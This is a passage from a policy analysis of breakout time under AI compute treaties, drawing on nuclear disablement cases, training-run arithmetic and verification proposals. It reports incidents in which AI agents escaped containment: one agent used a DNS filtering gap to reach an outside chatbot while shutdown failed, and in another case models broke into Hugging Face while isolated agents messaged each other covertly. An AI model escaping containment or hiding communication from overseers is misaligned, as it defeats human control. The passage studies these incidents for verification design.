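North Korea kept all the equipment it removed. Hecker considered the disablement significant but thought North Korea could still reverse every step. When about a quarter of the fuel was out of the reactor, he estimated that restarting the whole complex would take 6 to 12 months, or 12 to 18 months if workers finished unloading the reactor and North Korea gave up its unused fuel rods. American officials expected a restart to take at least a year once disablement was complete, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant*.

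The unused rods mattered because North Korea could machine and clad them to refuel the reactor. Bending them would have added several months to refueling, because workers would have needed to recast the metal. Selling them abroad would have added about a year, because the fuel plant would have needed to make new uranium metal from scratch. North Korea refused to do either until the United States offered more in return. It also slowed its unloading of the reactor from 80 rods a day to 30, complaining that it had received only 200,000 of the 1 million tons of fuel oil it was due.

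Disabled equipment also decays. The inspectors' seals prevented maintenance, and the staff told Hecker that they would eventually be unable to restart the plants. During an earlier freeze, from 1994 to 2003, one building of the fuel plant deteriorated so badly that North Korea abandoned it. Hecker thought two larger, unfinished reactors also could not be salvaged.

In June 2008, North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of invited reporters. PBS (2008) reported that a State Department official who attended called it "a very important step". But workers had already stripped the tower's interior, and Hecker had pointed out in February that North Korea might find another way to cool the reactor. North Korea later did so, using water from the nearby river.

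North Korea stopped disabling its Yongbyon nuclear complex in mid-August 2008, after completing eight of the 11 steps on the American list. In September it had the IAEA remove the seals from the reprocessing plant. Arms Control Wonk's *North Koreans Reverse Disablement, Kinda* (2008) treated this as a serious signal but called the physical reversal "quite limited". Disablement resumed in October, after the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

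The lasting reversal came in April 2009. After the UN Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 25 April it announced that it was reprocessing fuel again. Hecker had expected this to take months, but it came less than two weeks after North Korea walked out of the talks. North Korea may have had a head start from the previous autumn. By its own account, it finished reprocessing 8,000 rods at the end of August.

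Disablement had helped supply those rods. Unloading the reactor made it harder to restart but also put spent fuel containing 10 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, roughly two bombs' worth, into a pool that North Korea controlled. Hecker had seen this problem and wanted North Korea to reprocess the fuel once more under IAEA supervision, then ship the plutonium out of the country.

The reactor stayed off much longer. On 2 April 2013, North Korea vowed to restart it, the Associated Press reported, and satellite photographs showed steam rising from the site by the end of August. Five months is slightly less than Hecker's lowest estimate, but inspectors had been gone for four years, and outsiders could not tell how much repair work North Korea had already done. While the reactor was off, North Korea also built a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges in the former fuel plant. Officials showed Hecker the hall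 in November 2010 and said that they had started building it in April 2009.

### Warheads in reserve

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011. It allowed each country to deploy 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Both countries took warheads off missiles that could carry more and kept them in their own stores, which the treaty did not limit. The negotiators knew that either side might reload quickly, so they also capped total launchers, including spare ones, at 800.

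*Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) estimated how many warheads each country could add with its existing forces and how long this would take. Less is publicly known about Russia, but Knox expected its timetable to be similar.

| Delivery system | Extra American warheads | Extra Russian warheads | Time to load them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bombers | 480 | 386 | Weeks |
| Submarines | 950 | 352 | About six months |
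| Land-based missiles | 400 | 376 | Several years |

The warheads already exist, so the differences between bombers, submarines and land-based missiles come from moving the warheads to the launchers and fitting them. For bombers, crews can drive the weapons from a central depot to the air bases under normal procedures. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* adds that hundreds are already stored at the bases, where crews could load them within days or weeks. Submarines have to return to port, which they do in rotation. America's land-based missiles are in 400 separate silos, and the air force lacks enough facilities and trained people to work on them all.

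The United States could load almost four-fifths of its extra warheads within six months, so the slow part matters less than it seems to. But the Federation of American Scientists thinks 400 to 500 extra warheads is a more realistic number for the submarines, because fully loaded missiles would leave commanders without the option of a smaller strike.

The United States also modified some of its launchers, closing four missile tubes on each of its 14 submarines and removing the nuclear equipment from some of its B-52 bombers. Reopening the tubes would take several months, perhaps years, and Congress has provided $62 million for the work. The air force estimated that restoring the bombers would cost $4.5 million (Albon 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*).

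New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to respect its numerical limits for another year, but Trump declined (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026). A witness at a Senate hearing had urged keeping the limits for that year because Russia could take warheads out of storage and fit them "very rapidly" (Breaking Defense, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

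Neither government appears to have announced a general reloading since then. In July, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva said Washington was not yet talking about an outright increase but had confirmed it was ready to draw on its reserve warheads (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*). In October, Balzer (2026) argued in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the Trump administration would be right to do so.

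Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found that no negotiations on limits were under way. According to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), Trump wants a treaty that includes China, but China has less reason to accept one because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Outsiders might not notice a small increase by the United States or Russia. Russia stopped exchanging data in 2023, and American officials thought that it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024.

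### Storage or destruction?

Iran recovered its stored IR-2m centrifuges, but it never got back the roughly 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium it shipped to Russia in December 2015. When it wanted a large stock again, it had to repeat the enrichment, and a year after it began exceeding the limits, it had only about a fifth of what it had held before the deal. Storing goods abroad works this well only if the owner cannot reclaim them. Iran had also stored some heavy water in Oman, and Heinonen warned that material stored abroad remained part of Iran's inventory unless Iran gave up ownership.

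Destroying equipment gains time only if the owner cannot easily replace it or manage without it. American warheads would be hard to replace. Congress required the government to be able to make 80 plutonium pits, the cores of warheads, a year by 2030, and officials admit they will miss the target. Even at 80 a year, making new pits for all 1,730 American reserve warheads would take more than 21 years. Russia may be able to process thousands of warheads a year, although the war in Ukraine could have reduced that capacity. If both countries destroyed their reserves, Russia could rebuild much sooner.

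None of these agreements removed the people who knew how to run the equipment. Hecker told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that plans to move Yongbyon's nuclear workers into other jobs were "on the back burner". Misztal and Ruhe expected Iran's experience since 2019 to speed up any later breakout, and they assumed that reinstalling about 1,850 stored advanced machines would take three weeks. They wanted any revived deal to require Iran to destroy those machines or ship them out.

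Brookings argued in 2015 that destroying the surplus centrifuges would be a serious mistake. Centrifuges break, so without spares Iran would have demanded a factory to make replacements, and a legitimate factory would have made it harder for intelligence agencies to spot parts going to a secret plant. With the surplus kept as spares, Iran could accept a halt to IR-1 centrifuge production until fewer than 500 spares remained.

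The need for spares is a good argument for storing IR-1s, which Iran was still using, but not IR-2ms, which the deal barred it from using for enrichment. Iran could have destroyed all 1,000 IR-2ms without gaining a claim to a factory for replacements, and the IR-2ms later gave it the most capacity. The owner of a downsized AI campus would have a similar claim to spare chips, but only enough to replace those that failed.

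## How can the calculation be applied to an AI campus?

For uranium, breakout time is the remaining separative work divided by the amount the centrifuges do in a year. Nearly the same calculation works for an AI campus, with FLOP in place of separative work. The main complication is that the campus's capacity changes during the breakout. The part of the site that already works can start training while technicians reconnect cables or reinstall accelerators, so dividing the required FLOP by a single capacity figure gives the wrong answer.

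### The formula

Let W be the total FLOP that a training run needs, and S the FLOP that the owner had already put into the model before deciding to break the agreement. The breakout time B is the number of days it takes to do the rest:

FLOP on day 1 + FLOP on day 2 + … + FLOP on day B = W − S

The FLOP on any one day depends on how much of the campus is working by then:

FLOP per day = accelerators working on the run × FLOP per second of each × utilization × 86,400 seconds

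Each term has a rough counterpart in the Iranian calculation.

| Uranium enrichment | AI training |
| --- | --- |
| Separative work units (SWU) | FLOP |
| Centrifuges | Accelerators |
| SWU per centrifuge per year | FLOP per second of each accelerator, times utilization |
| About 5,000 SWU for one weapon | Total FLOP for the run (W) |
| Enriched uranium in stock | A partly trained model (S) |
| Reinstalling stored centrifuges | Restoring the campus |

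The arithmetic is easier in full-campus days, where one full-campus day is the computation that the whole campus performs in a day. A run of 15 full-campus days takes 15 days on the whole campus and 150 days on a tenth of it. Suppose that restoring the campus takes 30 days, that all the missing capacity returns at the end, and that the tenth allowed by the cap trains in the meantime:

1. During the 30 days, a tenth of the campus does 3 full-campus days of work.
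2. That leaves 12, which the restored campus does in 12 days.
3. The breakout time is 30 + 12 = 42 days.

Under these conditions, each day of restoration adds nine-tenths of a day to the breakout time, however large the run is. The 30 days of restoration therefore add 27 days, which almost triples the breakout time for a 15-day run but lengthens it by less than a fifth for a 150-day run. Slow restoration thus gives proportionally much better protection against small runs than against large ones.

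The owner would finish sooner if the capacity returned gradually. If accelerators came back at a steady pace over the 30 days, the small run would end on day 29, before the last of them were working. This estimate is slightly too early, because engineers have to save the model and restart the run each time they add a large group of accelerators.

If other parties needed 30 days to notice the violation, their warning time in the 42-day case would be 12 days. If they needed 50 days, they would find out after the model was finished.

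### An example campus

The example below uses round numbers for a campus of about a gigawatt.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerators | 400,000 | Assumed, close to a real site |
| Speed of each | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | Recent Nvidia chips at 16-bit precision |
| Utilization | 40 percent | Assumed |
| One full-campus day | about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Calculated |
| Facility cap | 40,000 accelerators | Assumed, a tenth of the campus |

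The campus could be used for a small run or for a large one ten times the size.

| Run | Total FLOP | Time on the whole campus | Time at the capped size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 15 days | 150 days |
| Large | about 5 × 10²⁷ | 150 days | 1,500 days (4.1 years) |

A facility cap alone would let an owner who was willing to wait complete either run. The example therefore assumes that the agreement also bans runs of this size, as the MIRI draft would. An owner willing to break that ban could still train on the accelerators that the cap allows, so the last column also shows the longest that a breakout could take from scratch. For example, if restoring the campus took a year, the owner could finish the small run sooner by using only the capped part, which would take 150 days.

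### How realistic are the inputs?

The number of accelerators is close to that of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* raised the estimate for Abilene from 764,000 to 1,019,000 H100-equivalents on 1 November 2026. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) counts each Nvidia B200 or B300 chip as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so Abilene has the capacity of about 408,000 of them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that the site's developer, Crusoe, disclosed 50,000 chips of this generation per building, so eight such buildings would hold 400,000.

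Power is a useful cross-check. Epoch AI's *data centers* puts Abilene's computing equipment at 824 megawatts, or about 2 kilowatts per accelerator before cooling. That is a little more than the 1.5 to 2 kilowatts assumed earlier, which included cooling. On this basis, a site with 400,000 accelerators would need about a gigawatt, including cooling.

It is less certain that all these accelerators could work on one run. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are close together (usually within 10 kilometres) and share an operator or hardware owner, whether or not a network joins them. A campus whose buildings have separate networks would need extra work before it could train at the speed in the example, even if no agreement had ever restricted it.

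The example's cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would affect the United States far more than China. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI put one of them, Huawei's Wuhu campus, at 97,000 in November. The owners of China's biggest known sites could therefore comply with few or no changes, while Abilene's owner would have to give up or isolate nine-tenths of the site's capacity. SpaceX would have to give up or isolate a slightly larger share of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, which has about 14 times Horinger's capacity.

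Utilization matters as much as the number of chips. At 30 percent utilization, the small run would take 20 days on the whole campus, and at 50 percent it would take 12. Numerical precision matters even more. The example assumes 16-bit arithmetic, but Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit in their calculations for the MIRI draft, and these chips are about twice as fast at 8-bit. An owner who could train entirely at 8-bit precision with the example's utilization would need 7.5 days for the small run and 75 for the large one.

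The small run is about the size of the largest known training runs of 2025. No comparable public estimate supports the large run, but the long-term trend makes it plausible. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation used to train top models grew 1.5 billion times in 14 years. At that rate, about 4.5 times a year or tenfold every 18 months, the largest runs would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP around the start of 2027. The duration is also reasonable. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reports that outsiders usually estimate a developer's largest runs to last three to four months. In that time the example campus would do between 3 and 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, somewhat less than the large run.

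### Partly trained models as stored work

Iran's low-enriched uranium shortened its breakout time because Iran had already done most of the enrichment work. A partly trained model has the same effect. During a run, engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters and everything else they need to resume training. If an agreement took effect when a company was halfway through the large run, the company would have 75 full-campus days of work stored. If it later broke out, it would need 75 days instead of 150 to finish the run on the whole campus, or 750 days instead of 1,500 on the capped part alone.

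A capped site could also add to the stock. At a tenth of full capacity, it would do as much work in a year as the full campus does in 36.5 days, enough for two small runs or almost a quarter of the large one. This resembles the "creep-out" that Heinonen feared in Iran, where the permitted centrifuges kept enriching uranium. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by limiting the further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP, but inspectors would have to check what the site's accelerators were doing.

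Negotiators could ask Iran to ship its uranium to Russia, but the owner of a checkpoint could delete the declared copy in front of inspectors and secretly keep another. A trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes. The data needed to resume training make the checkpoint several times larger, but it still fits on a few disks. A cautious estimate should therefore assume that any checkpoint that existed before the agreement still exists.

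However, checkpoints probably lose value over time, whereas uranium enriched to 20 percent is as useful to a bomb-maker after five years as it was on the first day. The owner of a five-year-old checkpoint might prefer to start again with a better design, and would then have no stored work.

### No fixed amount for a dangerous model

Physics determines roughly how much weapons-grade uranium a bomb needs. Critics of the Iran estimate argued over whether to assume 13 kilograms or 27, which changes the answer by a factor of two. AI has no comparable figure, because, as Scher and colleagues write, nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. They chose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to be cautious, even though developers had already exceeded it. By their figures, DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

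The breakout time depends heavily on the choice of threshold. The example campus could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 42 minutes, and a tenth of it could do so in seven hours. If the parties regarded any model above the MIRI limit as dangerous, a facility cap of 40,000 accelerators would give them almost no warning, and they would have to rely on inspectors who could see what the accelerators were computing. Under a cap of this size, a training run would take months only if the model required hundreds of times more compute than that limit.

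The example's cap is not unusually lenient. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁰ FLOP per second as a cluster capacity used in regulatory proposals, which equals the theoretical speed of 40,000 of the example's accelerators. They also mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a first ceiling for a training run. A cluster with that capacity, running at 40 percent utilization, would reach this ceiling in less than three days.

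Al Ramiah and colleagues still prefer compute thresholds to tests of a model's abilities, because officials can measure computation before a model becomes dangerous and tests cannot cover failures that nobody has thought of. That is a good reason to use FLOP to trigger inspections, but it doesn't help a negotiator decide whether the breakout time that matters is 15 days or 150. Any estimate should therefore state the size of run it assumes.

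A country that wants a second bomb must enrich another 25 kilograms of uranium, but the owner of a finished model can copy it at almost no cost and test it without using it up. The campus that trained the model can run many copies at once. The dispute over whether Iran would want material for one bomb or several therefore has no equivalent for AI. Other parties would have to act before the first training run ended, because destroying the campus afterwards would not remove copies that the owner had sent elsewhere.

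### Reinforcement learning and experiments

Developers now train models in two stages, which a single total for "the run" doesn't show. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. Pretraining used to take nearly all the computation, but reinforcement learning took almost as much by the time of xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, according to a LessWrong discussion, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*.

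Reinforcement learning can make a large difference to a model's abilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. On a general measure of capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training, except in the case of GPT-4.5, a larger model.

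In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted a line that predicts a model's capability score from its release date and the quality of its pretraining. The data covered 19 models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate for the best open models, which gained 13.3 points a year. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to the leading companies' closed models, but it suggests that an estimate based on pretraining alone would miss a large part of what makes a model dangerous.

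W in the breakout formula therefore has to include both pretraining and reinforcement learning. If the two stages are equally large, a party that already holds a suitable pretrained model has only half the work left, and the small run takes 7.5 days on the whole campus instead of 15. However, accelerators spend much of reinforcement learning generating the model's attempts, usually at lower utilization than in pretraining, so 40 percent may be too high for that stage and the run may take longer.

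Experiments are harder to include. In Larsen and Dean's example, research uses most of a company's compute, and much of such research consists of trial runs. Iran knew how to operate a cascade before any dash for a bomb, but the owner of an AI campus who planned a model ten times larger than any before might need weeks of tests first, and the large run might still fail. Tests and failed runs would lengthen the breakout. However, the owner could do many of the tests on a capped site before deciding to violate the agreement, so other parties could not count on the delay.

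### Better algorithms

Better centrifuges let Iran do the required 5,000 SWU in less time, but no invention reduced the amount required. In AI, both numbers in the division change, because newer accelerators perform more FLOP per second and better training methods reduce the FLOP needed for a given level of capability.

The effect on the example is large. Suppose better methods divide the required FLOP by three each year. The table shows how long it would then take to train a model as capable as the one from the original large run on the same hardware.

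| Years after the agreement | Whole campus | At the capped size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 150 days | 1,500 days |
| 1 | 50 days | 500 days |
| 2 | 17 days | 167 days |
| 3 | 6 days | 56 days |

After two years, the capped site could produce the model almost as fast as the whole campus could at the start. If the required FLOP fell tenfold a year, the large run would shrink to the size of the small one within the first year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) also points out that as violations require less computation, more actors can commit them and enforcement becomes harder.

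The rate of three is an assumption, and recent evidence makes it difficult to choose a better one. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, tested on a sample of its own code (Pachocki, 2026). Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The paper, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed loss as a common measure on which developers could base safety standards.

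METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to data on pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The FLOP needed for a given model is not necessarily falling seven times as fast, because the trend alone does not separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, which also reduce loss.

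gw thinks that the acceleration has a fairly ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and released two years of accumulated research in one model in about March 2026. It could then quickly train larger models on computing capacity it already had. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern of the philosopher Toby Ord that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, but doubts that this is so. Ord had objected that newer models train on more code, which would flatter them on a test made of code. Ivanov found that using ordinary web text instead made little difference in open models.

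gw's explanation fits the timing well, and if it is right, the faster rate may not last. It would still be bad news for the parties to a cap. Their researchers could keep improving training methods on small sites for years without a chance to use them at full scale, and a country that broke out would apply all the improvements at once. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers the drawbacks of a limit based on pretraining loss, and Lorica notes two that Anthropic raised: companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning, or use the delay to find better ways to train. A cap on hardware would leave both routes open. The MIRI draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as the size of training runs.

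Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly lower compute thresholds, using tests of when developers have matched an older model with less computation. In the example, if the FLOP required for the large run fell by two-thirds a year, the parties would have to reduce the cap from 40,000 accelerators to about 13,000 after one year and 4,400 after two to keep the run at 1,500 days.

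## How much warning does a grandfathered campus give?

The owner of a grandfathered campus could train at full scale without rebuilding anything. The terms of the exemption determine whether that would break the agreement.

### Three kinds of exemption

An unconditional exemption lets the owner run the campus as before and enlarge it. A frozen exemption lets the owner run any workload but not add capacity. A conditional exemption restricts what the owner may compute, most likely by allowing the campus to serve finished models to customers but not to train large models.

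Breakout time only makes sense for a conditional exemption. Under the other two kinds of exemption, full-scale training stays lawful, so the owner has no restriction to escape. The example campus could complete 24 small runs a year, or a large one every five months, and other parties would have no grounds to object. If drafters lifted the cap for a site but still banned such runs there, the exemption would be conditional, because someone would have to check what the chips were doing.

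A freeze is still better than nothing. AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months, and after a year and a half of growth at that rate, a campus would finish the small run in under four days. Like the cap, the freeze would work best if measured in H100-equivalents, since accelerators keep getting faster.

Under a conditional exemption, engineers can break out by stopping the software that serves customers and starting a training job. Restoration takes almost no time, so the breakout time is about the length of the training run, which is 15 days for the small run and 150 days for the large one.

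### How fast can intact hardware stop and restart?

The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 because an AI agent that was supposed to be training offline had contacted an outside chatbot. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send the chatbot questions. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

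OpenAI can now stop jobs much faster. It described its new controls in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A central system called Control Room halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The delay occurs because the servers briefly store each permission to run before checking it again, and engineers are trying to eliminate the delay. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that the system covers all research inference, including the attempts that models generate during reinforcement learning. Pretraining produces no such output, so the 35-second limit may not apply to it.

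The pause lasted 11 days, but restarting the hardware probably took little of that time. OpenAI investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". During the pause, OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. An owner racing to finish a banned model would skip all this. Eleven days is therefore an upper limit on the restart time of a site already set up for training, and it could be hours.

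A campus that had served customers for years might take longer. Engineers would have to load the training data and test the network fabric for faults that inference had never exposed. If this took a week, the breakout times would rise to 22 and 157 days. But other parties could not rely on the extra week, because the owner could do much of the preparation while the campus was still complying.

Other parties might also learn of the restart late. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, 22 days earlier. If the example campus had begun the small run that day, the run would have finished a week before the announcement. No treaty required OpenAI to report sooner, but the delay shows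 why other parties could not depend on company announcements.

### Accounting for the use of chips

Other parties would need to know what the chips were computing. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI development short of switching the chips off requires verified accounts of how they are used. Otherwise, a company could do the prohibited work on unmonitored computing power.

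The compute reallocation proposal by Larsen and Dean describes how such accounts would work:

1. The company logs every job, with the chip type, the time and the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). For research jobs, it also records the owner, the code, the datasets and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customer requests, it records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the results feed into training. It keeps transcripts too, except for customers whose data it has agreed not to retain.
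2. Staff and AI tools sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't. They convert different chips to a common unit and estimate how much computing power was idle, which in the example is 7 percent.
3. Every two weeks, the company publishes the totals and an estimated error rate. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as not improving capabilities.
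4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Larsen and Dean concede that the basic version of their proposal is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. Executives might lie, or employees might conspire without their knowledge. Two of the attacks that most worry Larsen and Dean don't require an explicit lie. A company could use computing power outside the accounts, or label capabilities research as something else. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. But Larsen and Dean wrote the proposal quickly and say they are "not very confident" in any given detail.

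Suppose the 6 percent means an owner could secretly use up to 6 percent of a campus for training. The table shows how long the two runs would take at that share and at larger ones.

| Share of the campus used for training | Small run | Large run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 percent | 15 days | 150 days |
| 50 percent | 30 days | 300 days |
| 10 percent (the size of the cap) | 150 days | 1,500 days |
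| 6 percent | 250 days | 2,500 days |

For a single campus, this error would be tolerable, because the owner could hide less capacity than the facility cap lets it run openly. But Larsen and Dean's proposal covers whole companies. A company with five campuses of this size could hide the equivalent of 30 percent of one campus. If it could gather that capacity at one site, it would finish the small run in 50 days.

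The reporting interval is a more serious weakness. If an owner began the small run on the whole campus on the first day of a two-week reporting period, only one day of training would remain when the period ended, and the auditor would not yet have checked anything. The large run would have 136 days left. After two years of the algorithmic progress assumed earlier, the large run would take only 17 days, and the same report would leave three days' warning. Reports every two weeks may be enough to track a gradual slowdown, but a treaty would need auditors who could see jobs while they were running.

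Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think inspectors could already detect a hidden training run. AI companies keep extensive logs for their own purposes, and could give American and Chinese inspectors read-only access to the logs and to live data on chip use. Inspectors on site could also confirm that a data center was equipped only for inference. Choussat and Khoja compare hiding a training run from such inspectors to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing.

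The comparison is convincing for a run that uses the whole campus, since such a run would displace nearly all the customers' requests. It is less convincing for a run on a small part of the site, because the owner produces the logs and could falsify them. A July 2026 incident at OpenAI also suggests some caution. Its models escaped from an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been exchanging messages through an internal service for software packages. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI began treating this as a security incident only the day after the service crashed. A few hidden messages are much easier to miss than a campus-wide training job, but OpenAI had full access to its own systems and no reason to deceive itself.

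### Training that looks like customer service

A rule that the campus may only serve customers also needs a careful definition of training. During reinforcement learning, accelerators spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks, which is itself inference. Companies can also train new models on the answers they give to customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, 2 percent of the company's compute goes to customer requests whose answers it later uses for training.

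Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes a stricter condition, under which monitored chips may only run inference from permitted models. Auditors could check this by sampled recomputation, which means using trusted hardware and the permitted model to repeat a random selection of the campus's work. If the results differed by more than small numerical errors could explain, the campus must have been running something else. This would catch ordinary reinforcement learning, because training changes the model's parameters, which soon no longer match the permitted version. Auditors could only sample declared work, so they would also need to account for any undeclared computation.

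However, the owner could use a permitted model to generate training data and then train a new model on it elsewhere, and every calculation at the campus would still pass the check. Larsen and Dean would count generating such data as capabilities research, so their accounts would cover this case if the company classified the work honestly. An exemption should therefore restrict what the owner does with the campus's output as well as which models it runs.

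Lui supports further work on inference-only checks but warns against relying on them alone. The alternative is to verify training itself, for example by checking that each run stays below an agreed number of FLOP. This is probably harder but would allow some training to continue.

### Can monitoring make up for the missing delay?

Exemption has large practical advantages. Downsizing the example campus to meet the cap would mean removing 360,000 accelerators, worth $14.4 billion even at the H100's price of $40,000 each. An exempt owner would keep them all and could continue serving customers, perhaps more than before. In Larsen and Dean's example, limiting capabilities research raises the share of compute that goes to customers from 19 to 51 percent. An exemption would also be quicker to agree, because nobody would have to move or destroy anything. Governments that refuse to give up hardware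 might accept it, but a ban on large training runs would still be hard to sell to President Trump, who said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

These advantages depend on monitoring that other parties trust. David (in Somerville) argues that verification tools would let data centers switched off under a training pause run again, making a treaty less costly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to examine six ways to verify how countries use large numbers of AI chips. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could start using these with relatively little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are. The other three use security features in the chips, devices that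 intercept data passing between chips, or sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined country could get around all three until researchers have made substantial progress.

Better monitoring can make up for some of the missing restoration delay. If inspectors noticed a violation after three days instead of 30, other parties would have 147 days' warning of the large run instead of 120, and 12 days' warning of the small run instead of none. The 27 days gained are slightly less than a 30-day restoration time would add to the warning of the large run. But inspectors could monitor a partitioned or downsized campus just as closely, and the restoration time there would add further warning. At a grandfathered campus, monitoring also cannot give more warning than the length of the run. Even if the owner expelled the inspectors on the first day and everyone understood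 why, other parties would have only 15 days to stop the small run.

Monitoring would provide more time only if the system could also stop the chips. OpenAI has built Control Room so that models stop producing output if Control Room fails. If the parties to a treaty jointly controlled a similar system, an owner who expelled the inspectors would have to defeat or replace it before training could begin. The time this took would count as restoration time, even though every accelerator and cable was still in place. With current technology, though, a cautious estimate would set that time at zero, because the owner has physical control of the chips and could prepare a way around the system in advance.

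## How quickly could a partitioned campus be reconnected?

The owner of a partitioned campus has to rejoin the parts before training at full scale. The work ranges from changing a setting to digging trenches for new fiber. The example campus would have ten parts, each with its own fast fabric and 40,000 accelerators, just within the cap.

### Why bandwidth separates training from serving users

Partitioning a campus limits training because copies of a model in training must keep combining their updates, which takes far more bandwidth (data carried per second) than serving customers does.

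Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculated the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. They assumed that the accelerators work in pods, which are tightly connected groups, of 128 H100s each:

1. After each training step, a pod sends one correction per parameter, at two bytes each. That makes about 810 gigabytes, and the pod receives the same amount back.
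2. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so the pod needs 131 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction.
3. In inference, the pod exchanges only text with the outside. It can read about 40,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, and at 17 bits per token this takes 85 kilobytes per second (kB/s).

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart found that a limit of 125 kB/s would let text through and slow training about a hundredfold, even with training methods that communicate 10,000 times less. At that speed, loading the model onto a pod would take 75 days, so they suggest equipment that occasionally opens a fast connection, for instance once every 48 hours.

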